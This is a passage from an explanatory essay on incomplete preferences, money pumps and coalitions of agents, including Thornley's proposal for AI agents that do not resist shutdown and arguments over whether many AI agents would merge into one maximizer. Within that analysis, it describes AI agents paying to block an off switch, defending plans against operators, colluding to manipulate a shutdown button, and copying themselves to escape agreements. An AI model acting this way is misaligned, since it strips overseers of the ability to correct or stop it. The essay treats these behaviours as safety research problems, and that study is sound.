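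John won't swap mushroom for anchovy as a first step toward pepperoni if he expects David to keep the anchovy. A single planner with their combined preferences would make that swap and at worst end up with anchovy, which it doesn't rank below mushroom. If John's utility is 1 for anchovy, 2 for mushroom and 3 for pepperoni, he agrees to the first swap only if he thinks there is at least an even chance that David will agree to the second, from anchovy to pepperoni.

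Even if John and David followed Caprice as a group, John would still need David's promise to protect him. Caprice excludes staying with mushroom, because both prefer pepperoni, but it allows them to stop at anchovy, which leaves John worse off than when they started.

Thornley's agent avoids both being drained and missing sure gains. A market usually avoids being drained without any planning, because ownership protects it from outsiders. To avoid missing sure gains, its traders must make agreements and keep them. Soares and Wentworth were right that such agreements are worth making. But the agreement that keeps John and David from a dominated result only has to cover the offers they expect. It doesn't have to rank every pizza, just as a single planner doesn't have to complete its preferences before making a plan.

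### How gaps affect gambles

Most of these examples involve certain outcomes, and gaps in preferences cause more problems when outcomes are uncertain. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, imagines a consumer who always wants more apples and more oranges. The consumer can't rank keeping what they have against trading two oranges for four apples, or against trading two apples for four oranges.

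Now someone offers to flip a fair coin to decide which of these two trades takes place. On average, the consumer gains

½ × 4 − ½ × 2 = 1

apple, and likewise one orange. They certainly prefer an extra apple and an extra orange to nothing, so it seems that they should want the coin flip. But they will never take home the average. They will take home the result of one trade or the other, and they don't prefer either to what they already have.

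Lederman turns the second thought into an axiom called *Negative Dominance*. If you prefer one gamble to another, you must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. If your preferences are complete, you satisfy this axiom under every reasonable theory of choice. But if there are enough gaps in your preferences, Negative Dominance and some other plausible assumptions conflict with independence, the axiom about mixing each of two options with the same third one. Lederman keeps Negative Dominance, weakens independence, and proves that the resulting theory is consistent.

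A group of expected-utility maximizers doesn't have this way out. In Soares's million-dollar example, either result leaves one trader a dollar poorer, so the unanimity rule ranks neither above doing nothing. Yet both traders want to accept the gamble beforehand, and a group that respects their wishes violates Lederman's axiom, Negative Dominance. The group also satisfies independence, because if every member prefers one gamble to another, they all still do after both are mixed with the same third gamble. To obey Negative Dominance, the group would have to turn down a gamble that gains each trader about half a million dollars on average.

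A single consumer who obeys the axiom can also miss large gains. Suppose the apple-and-orange flip is offered a hundred times. Someone who judges each flip separately and refuses it ends up with nothing extra, while someone who accepts them all has about a 99.9% chance of gaining both apples and oranges. Negative Dominance allows the consumer to want all hundred flips as a package, since some results of the package are better than nothing, but the consumer would have to consider the flips together.

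In a milder case, someone tosses a coin to put the egg in one of two closed boxes and the album in the other, then adds a dollar to the left box. Philosophers disagree about whether you should take the left box. It offers the same chance of each prize as the right box, plus a dollar. But however the coin landed, one box holds the egg and the other holds the album, and adding a dollar to either one doesn't make you prefer it.

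Bales and colleagues hold that you may take either box. Their principle, *Competitiveness*, permits an action if its result is no worse than the results of the alternatives in every state of the world. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) argues that you must take the left box because it gives you the same chances of better outcomes. The argument's premises are transitivity, the *sure-thing principle* (a relative of independence), and the claim that reasoning from chances is sound at least where everything is comparable. A committee of expected-utility maximizers would vote unanimously for the left box, because each member expects more from it, whichever prize they prefer.

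The disagreement affects Caprice because agents rarely know which trades they will be offered, a point Wentworth raised against Thornley. Suppose an agent with a mushroom pizza can swap it for anchovy, and there is a 50% chance that an offer of pepperoni will follow. It prefers pepperoni to mushroom and doesn't rank anchovy against either. Thornley treats the first swap as a gamble. If the agent would accept the pepperoni offer with probability p, swapping gives it pepperoni with probability ½p and anchovy otherwise. The agent may have no preference between this gamble and mushroom, in which case it can keep the mushroom.

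One of Thornley's critics thought that this was still a dominated choice. If the offer of pepperoni comes, the agent could have had something better than mushroom, and if it doesn't, the agent could have had something no worse. Thornley replied that anyone who always preferred gambles on these grounds would have preferences that ran in a circle:

1. They would prefer the album to a coin flip that gives the album minus a dollar on heads and the egg plus a dollar on tails.
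2. They would prefer that flip to the egg.
3. They would prefer the egg to a flip that gives the egg minus a dollar on heads and the album plus a dollar on tails.
4. They would prefer that second flip to the album.

In each comparison, the preferred option is a dollar better on one result of the coin flip and unranked against the alternative on the other. The critic's principle therefore produces the kind of preference that a money pump can exploit.

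Gambles do strengthen Wentworth's complaint about the first step. Suppose an agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when every utility function in a finite set agrees, as in the theorem of Dubra and colleagues, and can choose between plans at random. The separating-line argument then applies to its plans. Any plan that no other plan dominates maximizes some weighted sum of the agent's utility functions, and that sum is itself a utility function. In John and David's case, with a weight of ⅓ for John and ⅔ for David, anchovy and pepperoni both score 7/3 and mushroom scores 4/3, so the contract that sometimes keeps David's veto does what a maximizer with these utilities might do.

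In any one decision problem that it fully understands, an agent of this kind must either act like an expected-utility maximizer or choose a dominated plan. Its preferences are still incomplete in that it is free to pick the weights, and it can pick different ones for the next problem it didn't foresee. An agent that follows Lederman and weakens independence isn't subject to this argument, but it has to refuse some gambles that look good on average.

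### Keeping an AI willing to shut down

The dispute matters in practice because Thornley wants to build AI agents with incomplete preferences on purpose. He wants an agent that does useful work and never resists being switched off. Two theorems, one by Soares and colleagues in 2015 and one by Thornley in 2024, suggest that this is hard to achieve with complete preferences. If an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between a short life and a long one, any small improvement to the long life gives it a reason to avoid shutdown, and any small improvement to the short life gives it a reason to seek shutdown.

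A preferential gap doesn't turn into a preference in this way. In the version Thornley published in 2025, the agent has preferences between many possible lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. He defines preference by behaviour, so having no preference means choosing at random. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It acts like someone certain that they can't change their chance of dying at any given moment.

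Suppose an agent is trying to make money for its user and could spend $10 of that money on blocking the off switch.

| | User's money if shutdown comes early | User's money if shutdown comes late | Chance of early shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | $100 | $200 | 50% |
| Block it | $90 | $190 | 5% |

An ordinary maximizer of the user's money would block the switch, because blocking it raises the average from $150 to $185. Thornley's agent compares outcomes only when they have the same timing, early or late. Blocking costs $10 in both cases, so the agent leaves the switch alone. The same reasoning applies to an agent that wants something useless, such as paperclips, which is why Thornley presents the proposal as a safeguard in case other attempts to give an AI good goals fail.

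If gaps tended to close, the safeguard would fail. Wentworth feared that an agent following Petersen's rule would settle at the outset on a plan in which someone presses the button, or one in which nobody does, and then defend that plan against its operators. Petersen agreed that his rule alone wouldn't prevent this, because it only keeps both kinds of plan acceptable. Thornley's further conditions have to stop the agent from giving something up to move between them. Petersen's bound on trammelling is more useful here than in a market, because lives sort neatly into classes by length.

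Wentworth also pictured the agent as a committee of two, with one member who cares only about what happens if someone presses the button and one who cares only about what happens if nobody does. Like John and David, they could gain by trading. The first might let the second keep the button unpressed in some situations in return for having it pressed in others, and the pair would then manipulate the button. Petersen replied that a single agent with gaps in its preferences is different from a group, though he thought collusion would be a serious obstacle to building the agent from such members.

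Thornley's training method doesn't create members. The agent repeatedly chooses between lives of different lengths and earns less reward if it keeps choosing the same length. It can't see or remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose at random. Thornley and his coauthors reported in 2025 that this worked with simple reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards.

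Those experiments leave open whether a more capable agent would keep its gaps. If it can stick to a plan, it has no need to close them to avoid money pumps. But in the proposal that prompted Wentworth and Lorell's reply, Thornley conceded that the agent may have no reason to keep them either. An agent that prefers one thing to another has a reason to protect that preference, because losing it would lead to choices it now dislikes, but filling a gap leads only to choices it already finds acceptable. Thornley called this a serious limitation and considered, as one remedy, training the agent to value its present pattern of preferences for its own sake.

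## Whether a collection of AI agents would act as one maximizer

Soares tests any argument that a group will pass up a gain by asking whether its members could find a way to end up richer if they were as clever as you and badly wanted more goods. If so, he expects them to find it. He therefore thinks that agents capable enough not to waste resources will combine into something that acts as one agent.

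In the dialogue, Wentworth said that the world is full of systems that nobody can money-pump but that still miss gains. He suspected that even the individual traders in a market are better described as small markets than as maximizers. Both men could be right, since Soares was talking about agents more capable than any that exist and Wentworth about bacteria, people and stock exchanges. Which view fits AI agents depends on how easily they can make deals and how reliably they can keep them.

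### Trading or merging

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI, thinks AI agents could make such deals much more easily than people. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, considered two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but adds others, because the managers of a bigger company have more room to pursue their own interests. Two AIs could merge by building a third AI to serve both of them, and if they built it well, it would have no interests of its own.

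Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, drew two conclusions from this. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live safely among far more capable machines if the machines kept the peace with each other under the same laws that protect human property. Dai replied that machines able to merge their utility functions would have no reason to use laws among themselves. He also concluded that *corrigible* AIs, which let people shut them down or change them, might lose out to AIs that are free to merge, because a corrigible AI could hardly merge with one that isn't corrigible.

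Merging would also solve the problem of broken promises. Dai's example is a country that has a 90% chance of conquering its neighbour in a war that would cost each side $1 trillion. Both would do better to roll a ten-sided die and let the stronger country take over unless it rolls a 1. But if nothing enforces the deal, the stronger country can roll a 1 and then invade anyway, which raises its chance of taking over to

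0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99

The weaker country therefore has no reason to agree to the die. Two AIs that had handed everything they owned to a jointly built successor could not break their deal in this way.

This assumes that each AI can show the other what it values. A neural network's values may be spread too thoroughly through it for anyone to separate them from the rest. Dai answers that some AIs will have values that are easy to separate, and that these AIs will outcompete the others because they can merge. That may be true eventually, but it is a prediction about competition between designs that don't exist yet.

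### Services that stay separate

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that advanced AI could consist of many separate services. One might translate, another might design new AI systems, and a third might criticize the designs. He called the case for treating such a collection as a single agent "extraordinarily weak".

One of his reasons is that a service can easily satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A system that never does anything satisfies them, and so does one that acts only once, because a single choice can't conflict with another. A translation program can be rational in this sense without having any goal beyond translating the page it is given.

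Drexler adds that there is no standard way to combine several agents' utilities, and that rational agents often reach outcomes they would all like to change. These points don't settle much, because a group can bargain over how much weight each member gets, and Soares's claim is that capable agents would find a way out of outcomes they all dislike.

He is more convincing when he explains how designers could prevent this. Someone who uses one system to propose plans and another to find fault with them doesn't want the two to reach an understanding. If each is a fixed function, which gives the same answer to the same input every time, neither can negotiate or adapt to the other's purposes. A client can also go to one service and ignore its competitor, which would be impossible if they really were a single agent. (The middleman who profited from Alice and Bob relied on the same freedom to deal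 with each of them separately.)

Drexler concedes that people could build a unitary agent out of services, and that one could also emerge unintentionally. This might happen, for example, if engineers train a whole chain of services on a single final score. The training would adjust every service to raise that score, giving the chain a common objective without any negotiation.

*My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of services. But this is little evidence about whether the services will stay separate once they can make agreements of their own.

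### Agents as coalitions

In *Coalitional agency* (2024), Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, treats a single agent's goals as members of a coalition that bargain with each other and try to preserve themselves. He hopes to show that this is the natural form of agency, and that an agent devoted to one narrow goal results when the bargaining breaks down. His examples include the United States, which began as a coalition of states, and a person who still respects the wishes of their younger self.

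Ngo thinks a merged maximizer with fixed weights is a bad way to run a coalition. Suppose Alice's and Bob's utilities are each proportional to how much cake they get. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of these utilities will give all the cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or be indifferent to how it is divided. In the last case, a tiny bribe could determine the split.

This last arrangement can give both people more, on average, than an equal split. Suppose a day's ingredients make either two cakes to one person's taste or one cake to the other's, and Alice and Bob are equally likely each day to be the person whose cakes are easier to make. If they split the ingredients equally, that person gets one cake and the other gets half a cake, so each averages three-quarters of a cake per day. If that person gets all the ingredients, each averages one cake per day.

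Ngo accepts this kind of reasoning but doubts that such a deal would last. Alice and Bob would both have reasons to misreport their costs, and anyone who expected no more cake would want to leave. An ally of Alice could also divert Bob's share of the budget to her by offering the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them.

His disagreement with Soares is therefore largely about trust. He proposes that the members agree on procedures that reward honesty, such as having one person cut a cake and the other choose a slice. A prediction market might settle questions of fact, an auction might decide who carries out a plan, and a vote might decide what to value. Because influence in a prediction market depends on past winnings, such a coalition would have much the same hidden state as Wentworth's market.

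It is less clear what would hold the coalition together. Ngo suggests that an agent has reason to keep its past self's promises, because otherwise its future self may break the promises it makes now. He admits that this is speculative.

### When every member gains by joining

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) formalize part of this idea in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. In their model, an agent is a probability distribution over outcomes. It brings about outcome o with probability P(o), and its utility for that outcome is log P(o), so it most prefers the outcome it brings about most often. They chose the logarithm because developers train language models to give high log-probabilities to real text.

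Several agents with weights β₁, β₂ and so on, which add up to 1, form a composite agent by *logarithmic pooling*:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If you take logarithms of both sides, the composite's utility is the weighted sum of its members' utilities, minus a constant. A member gains by joining if its expected utility is higher when the composite chooses than when the member chooses alone.

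For example, suppose Alice and Bob both usually order a half-and-half pizza, but Alice sometimes orders pepperoni and Bob sometimes orders mushroom. The table gives them equal weights and uses natural logarithms.

| Who chooses | Pepperoni | Half-and-half | Mushroom | Alice's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 9% | 90% | 1% | −0.36 |
| Bob | 1% | 90% | 9% | −0.53 |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.1% | 93.8% | 3.1% | −0.32 |
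| Simple average | 5% | 90% | 5% | −0.45 |

Alice and Bob both gain from the logarithmic pool because it chooses the pizza they agree on more often than either of them does alone. They both lose from the simple average, which amounts to tossing a coin to decide who orders.

Lee and colleagues show that a member's gain is

H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

where H measures how random a distribution is and KL measures how far the composite's distribution is from the member's. KL is never negative, so everyone can gain only if the composite is less random than every member. A simple average is always at least as random as its least random member, so under that rule it is impossible for one member to gain without another losing.

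Logarithmic pooling also can't make every member gain if there are only two outcomes. If Alice orders pepperoni 80% of the time and Bob 60%, their equal-weight pool orders it about 71% of the time. Alice loses, because she would gain only if the pool ordered it more than 80% of the time. With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain, as in the table, but for some sets of agents no choice of weights achieves this. A member that gains may be made up of smaller agents, some of which lose.

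The same paper proves that any composite can be split into any number of different members. So, as with Wentworth's committees, being able to describe a system as a composite doesn't show that its members exist. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the members need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained network.

The model gives the composite fixed weights, and therefore a utility function, from the start, so it doesn't show that a group would become a single maximizer. Its gains also come from comparing the composite with members who choose at random. A maximizer with Alice's utilities would order half-and-half every time, for a utility of −0.11, and would gain nothing by joining Bob. The model suits language models, which usually pick their words at random from a distribution, better than it suits traders.

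### Copies of one model

A collection of agents is most likely to act as one maximizer if they are all copies of one AI and pursue the same goal. Ngo points out in the 2020 essay *AGIs as collectives* that whoever trains a generally capable AI will have strong incentives to copy it many times, and that the copies will work better if they can share what they learn.

This could let companies grow larger, Dai argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). Companies tend to stop growing at a certain size because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Workers shirk and hide information, and managers have to watch them. If all the workers were AIs that wanted what the chief executive wanted, almost all of these costs would disappear, even if the AIs had no explicit utility functions. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on Dwarkesh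 Patel's website, describes a hypothetical Google in which copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers.

If every member ranks all allocations the same way, no one vetoes a change that the others want, so the group has no preferential gaps beyond those of its members. The members also have no reason to lie to each other, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply. Two copies that have seen different evidence can share it.

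Two copies of a model can have different goals even if their weights are identical. If both have learned to get a good deal for their client, and one works for Alice and the other for Bob, they will disagree as much as Alice and Bob do. Copies that each care only about finishing their own task also have different goals. Copies act as one maximizer only if their goal refers to the same thing for all of them, such as the profits of one company.

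### Agents that work for different clients

If Alice's agent comes from one firm and Bob's from another, the agents are more like ordinary traders, though they have some advantages over people.

Two AI agents could draft a contract like John and David's in seconds, so even a small gain would justify making one. They can also make very small payments, which makes it easier to compensate whoever loses from a trade.

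It is harder to say whether the agents would share the same beliefs. They can exchange large amounts of evidence quickly, but some of the most useful information is what each client is willing to pay, which a good agent keeps secret. Agents that agree on the probabilities can keep fixed weights, but Critch showed that those that disagree would want to bet their influence on who is right.

AI agents may find it harder than people do to keep promises. Conditional commitments work between programs only if each can check the other's code. But the code of a language model is mostly a huge list of numbers from which nobody can reliably predict its behaviour, and many firms keep those numbers secret. The police can also find a person who breaks a contract, whereas a program might be able to copy itself elsewhere. Even an agent that would always keep its word can't stop Alice from replacing it or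 giving it new instructions. Alice could sign the contract herself, but then enforcing it would depend on the same courts as any other contract between people.

The weights in a group's utility function are also unlikely to stay fixed when clients come and go and firms keep releasing new models. If operators can correct an agent or switch it off, as Thornley's proposal is meant to ensure, they can undo any bargain it has made. Dai sees this as a competitive disadvantage, but anyone who worries about separately built AIs merging into one powerful maximizer could see it as a safeguard.

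So agents with different clients will probably act as one maximizer only to the extent their clients would agree to it. This could change if agents gained control of resources that no client could take back, because they could then merge in the way Dai describes.

### What experiments have measured

Experiments with language models have so far tested only parts of this question. *Utility Engineering* made individual models choose between pairs of described outcomes, and found that the choices of larger models fit a utility function more closely. Because the models had to choose every time, they couldn't show a preferential gap by declining. Thornley's dollar test, which checks whether a small improvement to one of two outcomes settles the choice for a model that was evenly split between them, would be more informative. But a study of single models can't show what happens when two of them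 work for clients who want different things.

In the main experiments of *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), groups of ten language-model agents each proposed whole numbers, one per agent, and the total had to match a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, didn't know how many others there were, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

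It is difficult for a group of agents to make their guesses add up to a target if they all react in the same way. If the target is 100 and ten agents each guess 12, the total is 120. If all ten then lower their guesses by 4, the total drops to 80, but if only five do, it is 100. In 7,150 preliminary runs with GPT-4.1, in groups of 3 to 15, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%.

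Riedl wanted to know whether the group as a whole carried information that its members did not carry separately. One of the tests compares two predictions of the group's next error:

score = I(error now; next error) − the sum over all agents of I(agent's guess now; next error)

Here I is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces your uncertainty about another. If the score is positive, the group's current error predicts its next error better than you would expect from adding up what the individual guesses reveal. This is called *synergy*. The test can miss some synergy because it subtracts information shared by several agents more than once.

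Riedl compared three sets of instructions. Agents in some groups received only the rules, agents in others were also given personalities, and agents in the rest were given personalities and told to think about what the others might do. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report that the groups showed synergy. But only with the third set of instructions did the guesses of three agents together carry much information about the group's next error; with the other two, this measure was indistinguishable from zero. Groups did better when their members both pursued the same target and took on different roles, and neither predicted success alone.

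These experiments test coordination, not whether the group has a utility function. All the agents had the same goal, so there were no conflicting preferences to combine. Synergy would also be a poor sign of a group utility function. Riedl and Rosas note that cloned or perfectly synchronized parts can provide only redundant information, so a group of identical copies could share one utility function and show no synergy. Alice and Bob's market could show plenty of synergy without having a utility function over its totals.

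The same measure detects synergy inside a single language model, between its *attention heads*, the components that pass information from one part of a text to another. Riedl and Rosas describe work on several families of models in which the middle layers had the most synergy, and disabling the most synergistic heads disproportionately hurt performance on complex tasks. Attention heads have no preferences to combine, so synergy between them shows only that the task requires them to work together.

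Experimental markets come closer to Wentworth's example because the agents have different clients. In 2025, Microsoft researchers built the Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where language-model agents buy on behalf of customers and sell on behalf of businesses. The buying agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so responding quickly helped sellers 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. These agents missed gains that were easy to find, so they fell well short of the traders Soares has in mind, though newer models may do better. The experiment did not test whether the market as a whole had consistent preferences.

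Acting together does not show that AI agents have a common utility function. The pizza committee has no utility function, yet its members act together when they swap plain cheese for pepperoni.

Researchers could test this directly by repeating the story of the crate with AI agents. They would give two agents different tastes, give the crate to one of them at random, and then make the pair the same offer whoever received it. If Wentworth's original description is right, the pair's answer will depend on who has the crate. The researchers could then let another set of agents make binding agreements before the crate arrives. If Soares is right, capable agents will agree on how to share the crate, and their answer will no longer depend on who receives it.
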